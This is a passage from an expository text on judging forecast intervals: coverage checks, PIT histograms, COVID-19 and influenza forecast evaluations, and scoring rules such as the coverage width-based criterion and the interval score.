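The reader can then compare coverage across horizons and periods. Pooling the horizons could hide bands that are too wide for next week and too narrow for next month, and pooling the periods hides failures like the one in the turbulence example.

Grouping forecasts by band width is less common, but it tests whether narrow bands contain the outcome as often as wide ones. In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) argues that the best probability a statistician can give that a particular confidence interval contains the true value is the stated level, unless the statistician knows that some feature of the interval, such as its width, goes with higher or lower coverage. The same reasoning applies to forecast bands. If narrow bands miss more often than wide ones, a reader shouldn't assume that the stated level is right for a narrow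 band.

For example, suppose the outcomes always have a standard deviation of 1, but a forecaster switches at random between bands of ±1.28 and ±3.29, using each half the time. The narrow bands cover 80% of outcomes and the wide ones 99.9%, for an average of 90%. The misses also come in random order, so this forecaster passes Christoffersen's test. Only sorting the bands by width shows that the narrow ones, which look most informative, miss one outcome in five.

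Pinson and colleagues found a real example at a 21-megawatt wind farm in Denmark. They compared how often the output fell below each forecast quantile with how often it should have. For one method, the average deviation over all quantiles and horizons was only 0.2 percentage points. They sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups by predicted output, and in the group with predictions between about 1.5% and 4.5% of capacity, the deviation reached 16 points. Large deviations in probability may matter little here, though, because the low quantiles are so close to zero that the corresponding errors in output are tiny.

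Splitting outcomes into groups can make a calibrated forecaster look unreliable by chance. With ten groups of 20 outcomes each, a forecaster with calibrated 90% bands has a 36% chance of five or more misses in at least one group. It is safer to choose a few groups in advance and treat a surprising result in one of them as a reason to collect more data.

The groups should also depend only on what the forecaster could know at the time. Suppose a perfect forecaster issues 90% bands for a normally distributed outcome, and a critic looks only at the highest sixth of outcomes. The bands contain only 70% of these, because the critic has selected the cases where the outcome was most likely to fall above the band.

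### Reading the histogram

If the forecaster has published the whole distribution, the reader can check more than one band. For each outcome, the reader finds the probability that the forecaster assigned to values at or below it, called the probability integral transform (PIT) value. An outcome at the forecast median has a PIT value of 0.5, and one at the 95% quantile has 0.95. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the PIT values should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, so their histogram should be roughly flat.

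The table shows the share of PIT values in each fifth of the scale for the three forecasters from the first section and for a fourth, whose distribution has the correct width but is centred half a standard deviation too low.

| Forecaster | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Flat |
| Narrow | 34% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 34% | U-shaped |
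| Wide | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% | Humped |
| Too low | 9% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 37% | Sloping up |

A U-shaped histogram suggests that the forecasts are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails, while a hump suggests that they are too wide. A histogram that slopes up to the right comes from forecasts that are too low, and one that slopes down comes from forecasts that are too high. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. With 20 bars, the share of outcomes in the middle 18 is the coverage of the central 90% band, and the share in the middle 10 is the coverage of the central 50% band.

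Their study of wind speed forecasts two hours ahead shows why it helps to look at more than one band. It compared three methods' forecasts for 5,136 hours at a site on the Oregon–Washington border. Each method's 90% bands covered between 88.4% and 90.4% of outcomes, and those of a standard time-series model came closest to 90%. But that model's 50% bands covered 55.6% of outcomes, while those of the other two methods covered about 51%.

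If the forecaster gives only a few quantiles, the reader can count the outcomes in each interval they create. For example, seven quantiles at 2.5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 97.5% create eight intervals, which should contain 2.5%, 7.5%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15%, 7.5% and 2.5% of outcomes. A reader with a single band can count only the outcomes below, inside and above it.

A flat histogram doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues reproduce an example by Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, the second's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third's distributions are 30% too wide. The high and low forecasts together produce a slight U shape, the wide ones produce a hump, and the combined histogram is almost flat. In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes,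 the 90% bands covered 89.5%, although every forecast was wrong. Separate histograms for the three students would have revealed these errors.

For the same reason, a U shape doesn't always mean that the bands are too narrow. Bands of the correct width that are sometimes centred too high and sometimes too low will also leave too many outcomes in both tails. Separate histograms for different periods can help distinguish these two causes.

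### COVID-19 cases: failure when cases were rising

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made by 24 teams one to four weeks ahead for the nation, states and counties. Only one team's 95% bands covered at least 90% of outcomes at all three geographic levels, and some teams' coverage was as low as 23%. No team's 50% bands covered more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

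The researchers divided each state's epidemic into phases using the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Cases rise when this number is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

| Phase | How the researchers defined it | Coverage of 95% bands | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | At least 90% probability that the reproduction number is above 1 | Fell below 50% in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves | Too low |
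| Peak | Between a rising and a falling phase | Mostly below 95% | Too low for most teams |
| Falling | At least 90% probability that the reproduction number is below 1 | Mostly below 95% | Too high |
| Low point | Between a falling and a rising phase | Highest of the four for nearly all teams | Often predicted further falls |

Most teams were slow to recognise when cases changed direction. They predicted too few cases on the way up and too many on the way down, and for weeks that turned out to be the peak, they most often predicted an increase. A baseline that always predicted no change scored better than most teams in the rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's greater uncertainty around its flat forecast.

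The teams' bands were therefore least reliable when hospitals and officials most needed a warning. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% bands contained fewer than half of the outcomes for states and territories, even one week ahead. The ensemble took the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile and was generally the most reliable forecast available. In the last set of case forecasts before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing them in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% bands for most locations at every horizon.

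Some of the difference between phases could arise even with perfect forecasts, because the researchers classified each week by what happened in it, which the forecasters could not know in advance. For example, a perfect 95% band would contain only 85% of the highest sixth of outcomes. But this effect can't explain why nearly all the teams had too little coverage over the whole period, when low and high outcomes should have balanced out.

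The most reliable team, LNQ-ens1, had coverage close to 95% in all four phases, but it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. A fair comparison with another team uses only the weeks that both teams forecast.

Australian forecasters had similar trouble with turning points. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, their combined forecasts tended to be too low at the start of a wave and too high at its peak. In the examples from early 2022, however, the bands were wide enough to contain the actual peaks. A PIT histogram would show the overestimates at the peak, which a count of misses alone would not reveal.

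### Influenza: three seasons, few independent outcomes

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of weekly US hospital admissions for influenza. Each forecast covered the current week and the next three. The table gives the coverage of the ensemble that the CDC used at the time, which weighted all teams equally.

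| Season | Weeks of forecasts | National, 50% bands | National, 95% bands | States and territories, 50% bands | States and territories, 95% bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 14 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 23 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 21 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 61.3% | 91.4% |

The 95% bands covered too few outcomes in all three seasons, both nationally and in the states. In 2022–23, national coverage fell short by 14 percentage points. The percentages for that season are consistent with 42 hits in 52 outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be 3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for a shortfall nearly five times as large.

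But the four horizons overlap, so the ten misses could have come from as few as three weeks. If all four horizons always missed together, the record would be equivalent to 13 independent outcomes with two or three misses. A calibrated forecaster has a 14% chance of two or more misses in 13, and a 2% chance of three or more. The actual record lies somewhere between this case and full independence. The states' figure of 81.2% comes from many more outcomes, but it adds less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would, because admissions in different states often rise together.

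Frutos and colleagues also tested six ensembles that gave more weight to teams with good recent scores. In 2022–23, these covered 71% to 79% of national outcomes, so none did better than the equal-weight ensemble. In the other two seasons, the six covered 89% to 96%. Coverage varied more between seasons than between methods, so a reader who saw only one season could easily have misjudged any of the methods.

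Average coverage over a season can hide a few weeks of poor coverage. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that 90% bands for several diseases often had close to 90% coverage. For influenza, coverage was usually higher, but it dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

The US figures for 2024–25 also show why checking two bands is useful. Nationally, the 50% bands contained 70% of outcomes, while the 95% bands contained 92%. About 22% of outcomes fell outside the 50% band but inside the 95% band, compared with an expected 45%. The forecasts were too wide in the middle and perhaps too narrow at the edges. Stretching the whole distribution by the same factor might raise the 95% bands' coverage to 95%, but it would also widen the 50% bands, which were already too wide.

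## Comparing the widths of competing bands

Width helps a reader choose between forecasters whose coverage is about equal. A narrower band is better when it is narrower because the forecaster knows more. But a forecaster can also make a band narrower by letting it miss more often, and a band with no width gets the best score under some formulas that combine width and coverage.

### Four forecasters with the same coverage

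Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes to show how much forecasters with similar coverage can differ. For each outcome, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. In weather forecasting, μ would represent everything a meteorologist could know about the current atmosphere, and the second draw would represent what nobody can predict.

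The ideal forecaster sees μ and always issues the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster sees μ but issues an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Hamill's forecaster, from the previous section, gives each task to one of three flawed students.

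| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% bands | Average width of 50% bands | Coverage of 90% bands | Average width of 90% bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 1.35 | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 1.49 | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 1.52 | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 1.91 | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Coverage is almost useless for telling these four forecasters apart, and their PIT histograms are all close to flat. Their bands differ much more in width. The climatological forecaster's 90% bands are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's because they cover the variation in μ as well as the unpredictable part. These two components each have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2 and the band is √2 times as wide.

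Gneiting and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a calibrated forecaster always issues the same distribution, that distribution's variance can't be smaller than the average variance of the true distributions. The two are equal only if the true distributions all have the same mean. Even then, some may be more spread out than others, so knowing which one applies can help.

Width alone doesn't show whether a band is in the right place. Two of Hamill's three students issue 90% bands as wide as the ideal forecaster's but centered half a standard deviation too high or too low, so these bands cover only 86% of outcomes. The third student's bands are wider and cover 97%, which brings the average across the three students to about 90%.

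The forecasters must also have forecast the same outcomes. In the previous section's example, bands must be three times as wide in turbulent periods as in calm ones, so a forecaster who submits only in calm periods will look much sharper than an equally skilled one who submits only in turbulent periods.

### When coverage is not quite equal

In real data, the narrower band often has slightly lower coverage too. The wind speed study by Gneiting and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, is an example. The persistence method uses the latest wind speed as a simple forecast and adds to it the 19 most recent errors that forecast would have made. The autoregressive method is a standard time-series model. The regime-switching method also uses readings from two nearby towers and fits a separate model to each type of weather.

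| Method | Coverage of 50% bands | Average width (m/s) | Coverage of 90% bands | Average width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 2.63 | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 2.74 | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 2.20 | 88.4% | 5.31 |

The regime-switching method's 90% bands are 19% narrower than the autoregressive method's, but they also miss more often, covering only 88.4% of outcomes. If the errors are roughly normal, the bands would need to be about 5% wider to cover 90%, which would raise their average width from 5.31 to 5.56 metres per second. That is still 15% below the autoregressive method's 6.55, so most of the difference in width probably comes from better information and modelling, not from the extra misses.

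The same adjustment reverses the order of the other two methods at the 50% level. Persistence has slightly narrower 50% bands than the autoregressive method, but the autoregressive bands cover 55.6% of outcomes. Scaled to 50% coverage, the widths would be about 2.6 for persistence and 2.4 for the autoregressive method.

Average width can also hide a lot of variation. Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the widths. In their study, the persistence bands varied most in width. This may be because each one depends on only 19 recent errors, so a single gust can widen it for many hours. Variation in width is useful if the bands widen when the outcome is harder to predict, but average width doesn't show whether they do.

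### How a flawed forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one

Gneiting and colleagues also found that a forecaster can meet one form of calibration and still be sharper on average than the ideal forecaster. Their proof uses two periods with different amounts of variation. Suppose, for example, that calm and turbulent periods alternate, and outcomes are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 in calm periods and 1 in turbulent ones.

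| | Ideal forecaster's band | Coverage | Flawed forecaster's band | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm periods | ±0.41 | 90% | ±0.65 | 99% |
| Turbulent periods | ±1.645 | 90% | ±1.31 | 81% |
| Average | 2.06 wide | 90% | 1.96 wide | 90% |

The flawed forecaster's bands are 5% narrower on average, yet their overall coverage is exactly right. Outcomes in turbulent periods are four times as spread out as in calm ones, so raising coverage from one level to another takes four times as much extra width. The flawed forecaster gets a lower average width by making the bands too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones to compensate.

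Checking bands at other levels wouldn't help, because the construction makes coverage correct on average at every level and leaves the PIT histogram flat. The reader would have to compare coverage between periods, or between wide and narrow bands.

Gneiting and colleagues show that the same problem affects each of the three forms of calibration they define. One of these, marginal calibration, requires the average of the forecast distributions to match the overall distribution of outcomes. They did not know whether a forecaster whose distribution changes over time could be sharper than the ideal forecaster while having both marginal calibration and a flat histogram.

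### Requiring calibration first

The usual rule for comparing bands is to discard any that are not calibrated and then take the shortest of the rest. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, justify it with a game between a forecaster and an adversary. The forecaster chooses a band, and the adversary chooses a penalty rate k, which can be any number from zero upwards. For a 90% band, the forecaster's loss is

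width + k × (0.9 − hit),

where "hit" is 1 if the outcome falls inside the band and 0 if it falls outside. On average, this equals the average width plus k × (0.9 − coverage). The adversary wants the second part to be as large as possible, and the best choice of k depends on the band's coverage:

- If coverage is below 90%, the second part is positive, so the adversary makes k infinitely large.
- If coverage is above 90%, the second part would reduce the forecaster's loss, so the adversary sets k to zero. The forecaster gains nothing from the extra coverage but still pays for the extra width.
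- If coverage is exactly 90%, the second part is zero whatever the adversary does, and only width matters.

The forecaster therefore does best with the shortest band that has exactly 90% coverage. For a smooth distribution with a single peak, this is the band whose two limits have the same probability density. If the density were higher at one limit, the forecaster could shift the band slightly in that direction to gain coverage, then shorten it until coverage returned to 90%.

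In the first section's waiting-time example, the shortest 90% band is 22% narrower than the central one, so two forecasters with the same information could give bands that differ that much in width. The next section covers whether a reader can rank bands without knowing how the forecasters built them.

Askanazi and colleagues object that the rule penalises excess coverage only through the extra width, and that it penalises undercoverage far too harshly. Suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A band of ±1.60 covers 89% of outcomes, so the rule rejects it in favour of the wide forecaster's ±3.29, which covers 99.9%. If the only alternative is the narrow forecaster's band, which covers 59%, the rule rejects both and can't rank them.

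Askanazi and colleagues assume records so long that chance doesn't matter. In a record of 100 independent outcomes, a forecaster with calibrated 90% bands has a 42% chance of covering fewer than 90. A reader who applied the rule literally would reject many good forecasters. In the wind study, the autoregressive method would win because only its bands cover more than 90% of outcomes, although the regime-switching bands are much narrower and cover only two percentage points less. The reader therefore has to allow some shortfall in coverage and decide how much.

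Limiting how large the adversary can make k can soften the rule. The loss is then the average width plus a fixed multiple K of any shortfall in coverage, which lets us rank two bands that both undercover. Askanazi and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of the width, so that K converts percentage points of coverage into percentage changes in width. With K = 1, one point of undercoverage counts the same as 1% more width.

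K has to be large enough that a forecaster can't gain by undercovering. For normal errors, cutting a 95% band to 94% makes it about 4% narrower, and Askanazi and colleagues find that a K of 5 or more prevents any gain from doing so. Cutting a 90% band to 89% narrows it by only about 3% if the errors are normal, but by slightly more than 4% if they follow a two-sided exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common. A K of 3.5 would therefore discourage undercoverage of a 90% band when errors are normal but reward it when they are two-sided exponential, and a reader seldom knows the distribution well enough to tell which case applies.

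The logarithm also means that a forecaster who knew this rule in advance could win with a band of almost no width. The logarithm of the width falls without limit as the width approaches zero, while the penalty for the shortfall can't exceed 0.9 × K. Askanazi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the logarithm only to compare bands that forecasters have already issued.

### Casella's paradox

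A simpler way to trade width against coverage is to charge for each unit of width and give credit for each hit. Suppose the loss is 0.2 times the width, minus 1 if the outcome falls inside. For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, the correct 90% band is 3.29σ wide, so its expected loss is

0.2 × 3.29σ − 0.9 = 0.658σ − 0.9.

A band of zero width incurs no width penalty and practically never contains the outcome, so its expected loss is zero. The correct band does better only if 0.658σ is less than 0.9, so σ must be below about 1.37. Above that, the zero-width band has the lower expected loss. Under this result, known as Casella's paradox, greater uncertainty about the outcome strengthens the case for a band that expresses no uncertainty.

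The table also gives the band that minimises the expected loss for each value of σ.

| Standard deviation | Loss of correct 90% band | Loss of zero-width band | Band with the lowest loss | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.57 | 0 | ±0.83 | 90% |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0 | ±1.18 | 76% |
| 1.5 | +0.09 | 0 | ±1.13 | 55% |
| 2 | +0.42 | 0 | Zero width | 0% |

The correct 90% band has the lowest loss only when σ is about 0.5. As σ increases, a forecaster has to reduce coverage to keep the loss low, and once σ reaches about 2, the best choice is a single point.

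The result even depends on the units. If a temperature forecast has a standard deviation of 1°C, the correct band has a lower loss than the zero-width one. In Fahrenheit the same standard deviation is 1.8, so the correct band has a loss of +0.28 and the zero-width band has the lower loss. The forecast is the same, but its band spans more of the smaller Fahrenheit units, and the penalty is still 0.2 per unit.

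Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied this behaviour in losses that combine size and coverage linearly, and suggested a different kind of loss to avoid it. In the version that Askanazi and colleagues describe, the penalty for width is width/(width + c), where c is a positive constant. This penalty rises towards 1 as the band widens but never reaches it, so it is always smaller than the reward for containing the outcome. With normal errors, a wide enough band then always scores better than a zero-width one.

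But the new loss still doesn't lead to 90% coverage. With c = 1, the best band covers about 97% of outcomes when the standard deviation is 1 and about 99% when it is 2. To get 90%, the reader would have to choose c using the true distribution, which the forecasters are trying to estimate.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Khosravi and co-authors introduced another way of combining width and coverage, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), around 2010. They used it both to compare bands and to train neural networks to produce them. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, give the formula, in which lower scores are better:

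- If coverage is at or above the nominal level: CWC = W
- If coverage is below it: CWC = W × (1 + e^(η × shortfall))

W is the average width divided by the range of the observed outcomes, and the shortfall is nominal coverage minus empirical coverage. The constant η controls how severe the penalty is, and Khosravi and co-authors proposed setting it to 50.

The table applies the formula to several 90% bands for a normal outcome with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes a long record and leaves out the division by the range, which would change all the scores by the same factor.

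| Band | Width | Coverage | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero width | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| ±0.82 | 1.64 | 59% | 9.9 million |
| ±1.640 | 3.28 | 89.9% | 6.73 |
| ±1.645 | 3.29 | 90% | 3.29 |
| ±3.29 | 6.58 | 99.9% | 6.58 |

One problem is that the score doubles as soon as coverage falls below the nominal 90%, because the factor in brackets jumps from 1 to slightly more than 2. A forecaster with 101 misses in 1,000 outcomes scores twice as badly as one with 100 misses and the same width. The band that covers 89.9% scores worse than the one that covers 99.9%, although the 89.9% band is half as wide.

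The more serious problem is the zero-width band at the top of the table. It has the largest possible shortfall, 0.9, which makes the factor in brackets about 3.5 × 10^19. But the formula multiplies that factor by a width of zero, so the score is zero, the best possible.

With η at 50, a band must be narrower than about 10^−19 to exploit this and beat the correct band in the table, so a forecaster who only narrows the band slightly will get a very poor score. A neural network can still reach zero width by giving the same value for both limits. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, report that networks trained with this kind of loss occasionally did so.

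### Pinson and Tastu's objection

Khosravi and co-authors used the criterion in two papers on wind power. Pinson and Tastu (2014) then objected in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* that it could give worse bands a better score. They argued that the perfect forecast should always get the best score, because otherwise a forecaster can improve the score without improving the forecasts, and nobody can trust a comparison based on it.

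Their counterexample uses an outcome between 0 and 1 with probability density 12(x − ½)², so values near the ends are common and values near the middle are rare. It doesn't rely on every band having zero width. The correct central 90% band runs from 0.017 to 0.983. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so its CWC equals its width, 0.966.

A second forecaster knows only that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. They randomly issue the full range 90% of the time and the single point 0.5 the other 10%. The full range always contains the outcome and the point practically never does, so coverage is again 90%. The average width is 0.9, which scores better than the correct band's 0.966. Yet none of these bands is informative, because the wide ones only state the possible range and the single points are almost certain to miss.

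The calibration-first rule also fails in the same example if the reader checks calibration only by average coverage. Both forecasters cover 90%, and the random one's bands are narrower on average.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) published a second comment, *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*, in the same journal issue. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to both comments in a two-page note, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. They analyse how the criterion affected the quality of the bands in their two papers and discuss other ways to construct and evaluate bands. The counterexample follows directly from the formula, so it remains a reason not to rank forecasters by this score, whatever effect the criterion had on those bands.

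### How general the trick is

Pinson and Tastu chose an unusual distribution, and the trick doesn't work for every outcome. Min and colleagues worked out when it does. They describe two doctors who want 60% bands for a patient's recovery time. Both doctors know that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice always says zero to four years. Bob says zero to five years three quarters of the time, and otherwise says the patient will recover immediately. Bob's coverage is 0.75 × 80% = 60%, the same as Alice's, but his average width is 3.75 years, compared with her four.

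Bob gains because the five-year band needs less width per percentage point of coverage than the four-year band (5/80 of a year instead of 4/60). More generally, the trick reduces the average width whenever some wider band has a lower ratio of width to coverage than the band at the stated level. This never happens with normal errors, because each additional point of coverage takes more width than the last.

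Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten datasets, using 90% bands from a standard conformal method. It reduced the average width in nine of them while leaving coverage almost unchanged. The reductions ranged from almost nothing to about 5%. For example, the average width fell from 20.46 to 19.59 for a bicycle rental dataset. But the researchers had added a bias to the data to imitate a badly specified model, and this bias makes the trick more likely to work. The results show that a small reduction in average width can be meaningless, but not how often this is true of published improvements.

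Splitting the outcomes by type of case won't expose the trick, because the choice between a wide band and an empty one is random. Every group of patients gets the same mixture, and the misses don't cluster in time either. Min and colleagues propose running the method repeatedly on the same case and measuring how much the width varies. A method with no random element always scores zero. A reader who has only the published bands can instead sort them by width, which would show that Bob's zero-width bands almost never contain the outcome.

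Widths can also vary without any intention to cheat. Some conformal methods train a model to estimate how uncertain each case is, so the widths change from one training run to the next. Min and colleagues warn that a researcher who trains the model several times and reports the run with the narrowest bands is cherry-picking.

### Repairs and continued use

Several researchers have changed the criterion so that a zero-width band no longer gets the best score. Shi, Liang and Dinavahi (2017), in *Direct Interval Forecast of Uncertain Wind Power Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a version that adds the penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two. With η at 50, a zero-width 90% band then scores about 3.5 × 10^19 instead of zero. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) adds a small constant to the width so that the score can't fall to zero.

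Adding the penalty doesn't solve the problem of random bands. In Pinson and Tastu's example, both forecasters have exactly 90% coverage and incur no penalty, so the random bands still have the lower score, 0.9 compared with 0.966. Shi and colleagues add a third term, the average squared distance from the outcome to each limit. This too is lower for the random bands, at 0.75 compared with 0.77.

Pearce and colleagues also add the penalty, but they average the width only over bands that contain the outcome, so that shrinking a band that has already missed does not improve a network's score. This also gives the right answer in Pinson and Tastu's example, because the random forecaster's only successful bands are the full ranges, and their average width of 1 is worse than 0.966.

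Researchers still use the criterion. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses the multiplicative form as its main measure, with η at 50. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to choose between models, with η at 20, a value chosen to allow coverage slightly below the target if the bands are much narrower. In the original formula, a shortfall of five percentage points multiplies the width by 3.7 when η is 20 and by 13.2 when it is 50. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty for undercoverage to the interval score, which the next section explains.

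Some evidence also supports the CWC. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 datasets, including some on which they had deliberately made the forecasts worse, and named the CWC as one of the two most dependable. They also note that its minimum is at zero width. Both findings can hold because a score can rank ordinary bands sensibly and still fail when a forecaster or a training algorithm exploits that minimum. A reader who sees a good CWC should therefore ask for the coverage and the distribution of widths behind it, especially if the forecaster used the CWC to build the bands.

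## Scoring width and misses together

The formulas at the end of the previous section failed because a forecaster could score better by giving a worse band. The interval score avoids this by measuring how far outside the band each miss falls. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the central band they believe in, which makes the interval score a proper scoring rule.

### The interval score

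Let α be the probability of a miss that the forecaster states, so α is 0.1 for a 90% band. If the band runs from l to u and the outcome is y, the score is:

- Outcome inside the band: u − l
- Outcome below it: (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y)
- Outcome above it: (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% band, the multiplier 2/α is 20, so each unit of distance outside the band adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. If a forecaster's 90% band for inflation is 2% to 4%, the score is 2 if inflation turns out to be 3.5%, 4 if it is 4.1%, and 22 if it is 5%. The multiplier is only 4 for a 50% band, which should miss about half the time, and 40 for a 95% band.

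Winkler described this score in 1972, and many researchers call it the Winkler score. According to Brehmer and Gneiting, it is the most common score for central bands, and several large forecasting competitions have used versions of it.

### Why the penalty rate is 2/α

Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to raise the upper limit by a small amount d. This adds d to the width whatever happens. If the outcome lands above the limit, which has probability p, it also reduces the penalty by (2/α) × d. The expected change in the score is therefore

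d − p × (2/α) × d = d × (1 − 2p/α).

This is negative, and so an improvement, as long as p is greater than α/2. Raising the limit also lowers p, so the forecaster should keep raising it until p equals α/2. For a 90% band, that leaves a 5% chance of an outcome above the limit, which puts the limit at the 95% quantile. By the same argument, the lower limit belongs at the 5% quantile.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the reader can use the same rate for every forecaster without knowing the true distribution. Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking, since converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score by 1.8. The score also avoids Casella's paradox, because a zero-width band is penalised for its distance from every outcome. If outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single point at the centre has an expected score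 of 16, nearly four times that of the correct 90% band.

The interval score is one of many proper scores for a central band. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a large family of them, which apply an increasing function to the limits and the outcome before measuring distances. They prove that only the interval score, apart from trivial changes such as doubling it, meets two further conditions: it stays the same when the same amount is added to the band and the outcome, and it treats misses above and below alike.

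### The three forecasters again

For outcomes that follow the standard bell curve, a 90% band of ±h has an expected score of

2h + 40 × [φ(h) − h × Q(h)],

where φ(h) is the height of the curve at h and Q(h) is the probability of an outcome above h. The table applies this to the three forecasters from the first section and to the better-informed one, whose errors have half the standard deviation.

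| Forecaster | Width | Coverage | Average penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.64 | 59% | 4.64 | 6.28 |
| Middle | 3.29 | 90% | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| Wide | 6.58 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 6.59 |
| Better-informed | 1.64 | 90% | 0.42 | 2.06 |

The narrow and better-informed forecasters issue bands of the same width, but the narrow one's score is three times as high.

The score penalises halving the correct width almost as much as doubling it. The narrow band scores 6.28, which is 52% worse than the middle one, and the wide band scores 6.59, which is 60% worse. A reader who sees only those two scores might think the forecasters are about equally good, and slightly prefer the one who misses four times as often as promised. Looking at the width and the penalty separately shows what is wrong with each band.

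Small errors in width barely worsen the expected score. A band of ±1.28 covers only 80% of outcomes, but its expected score is 4.46, 8% worse than the correct band's. A band can therefore have a good average score and miss twice as often as its label implies, so the reader still has to count the misses.

Averages of this score are also noisy, because a few distant misses contribute much of the total. If the narrow and middle forecasters forecast the same 20 independent outcomes, their average scores should differ by about 2.2, but the standard error of that difference is 1.3. With 100 outcomes, the standard error falls to 0.6.

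### Forecasters who beat the width comparison

The interval score gives the right answer in two cases from the previous section where average width and coverage did not. In the first, with alternating calm and turbulent periods, the flawed forecaster's bands were narrower on average than the ideal forecaster's, but its expected score is worse, at 2.86 against 2.58. The narrower bands reduce the score, but misses in the turbulent periods add more than this reduction because outcomes land further outside the bands.

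The second is Pinson and Tastu's random forecaster. Nine times in ten it gives the full range from 0 to 1, which always scores 1. Otherwise it gives the single point 0.5, which scores 7.5 on average because the average distance to the outcome is 0.375. The forecaster's overall average is 1.65, compared with 0.98 for the correct central band.

### Several bands in one score

Many forecasters publish several bands for the same outcome. Teams that contributed to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, could report a median and 11 central bands, from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine these into a weighted interval score. For K bands and a median m, it is

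[½ × |y − m| + the sum over all bands of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½).

The weight α/2 cancels the penalty rate 2/α, so each band contributes α/2 times its width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 3% for inflation, a 50% band of 2.6% to 3.4% and a 90% band of 2% to 4%. Inflation turns out to be 4.2%.

| Part of the forecast | Interval score or error | Weight | Contribution |
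|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% band | 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 90% band | 2 + 20 × 0.2 = 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.9, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 0.76 percentage points. If inflation had been exactly 3%, the score would have been 0.12, all of it from the widths.

With many evenly spaced bands, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole distribution. To compute the CRPS, one takes the forecast probability F(x) that the outcome is at most x, and compares it with what happened, which is 0 for every x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The score is the squared difference between the two, added up over all values of x:

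CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

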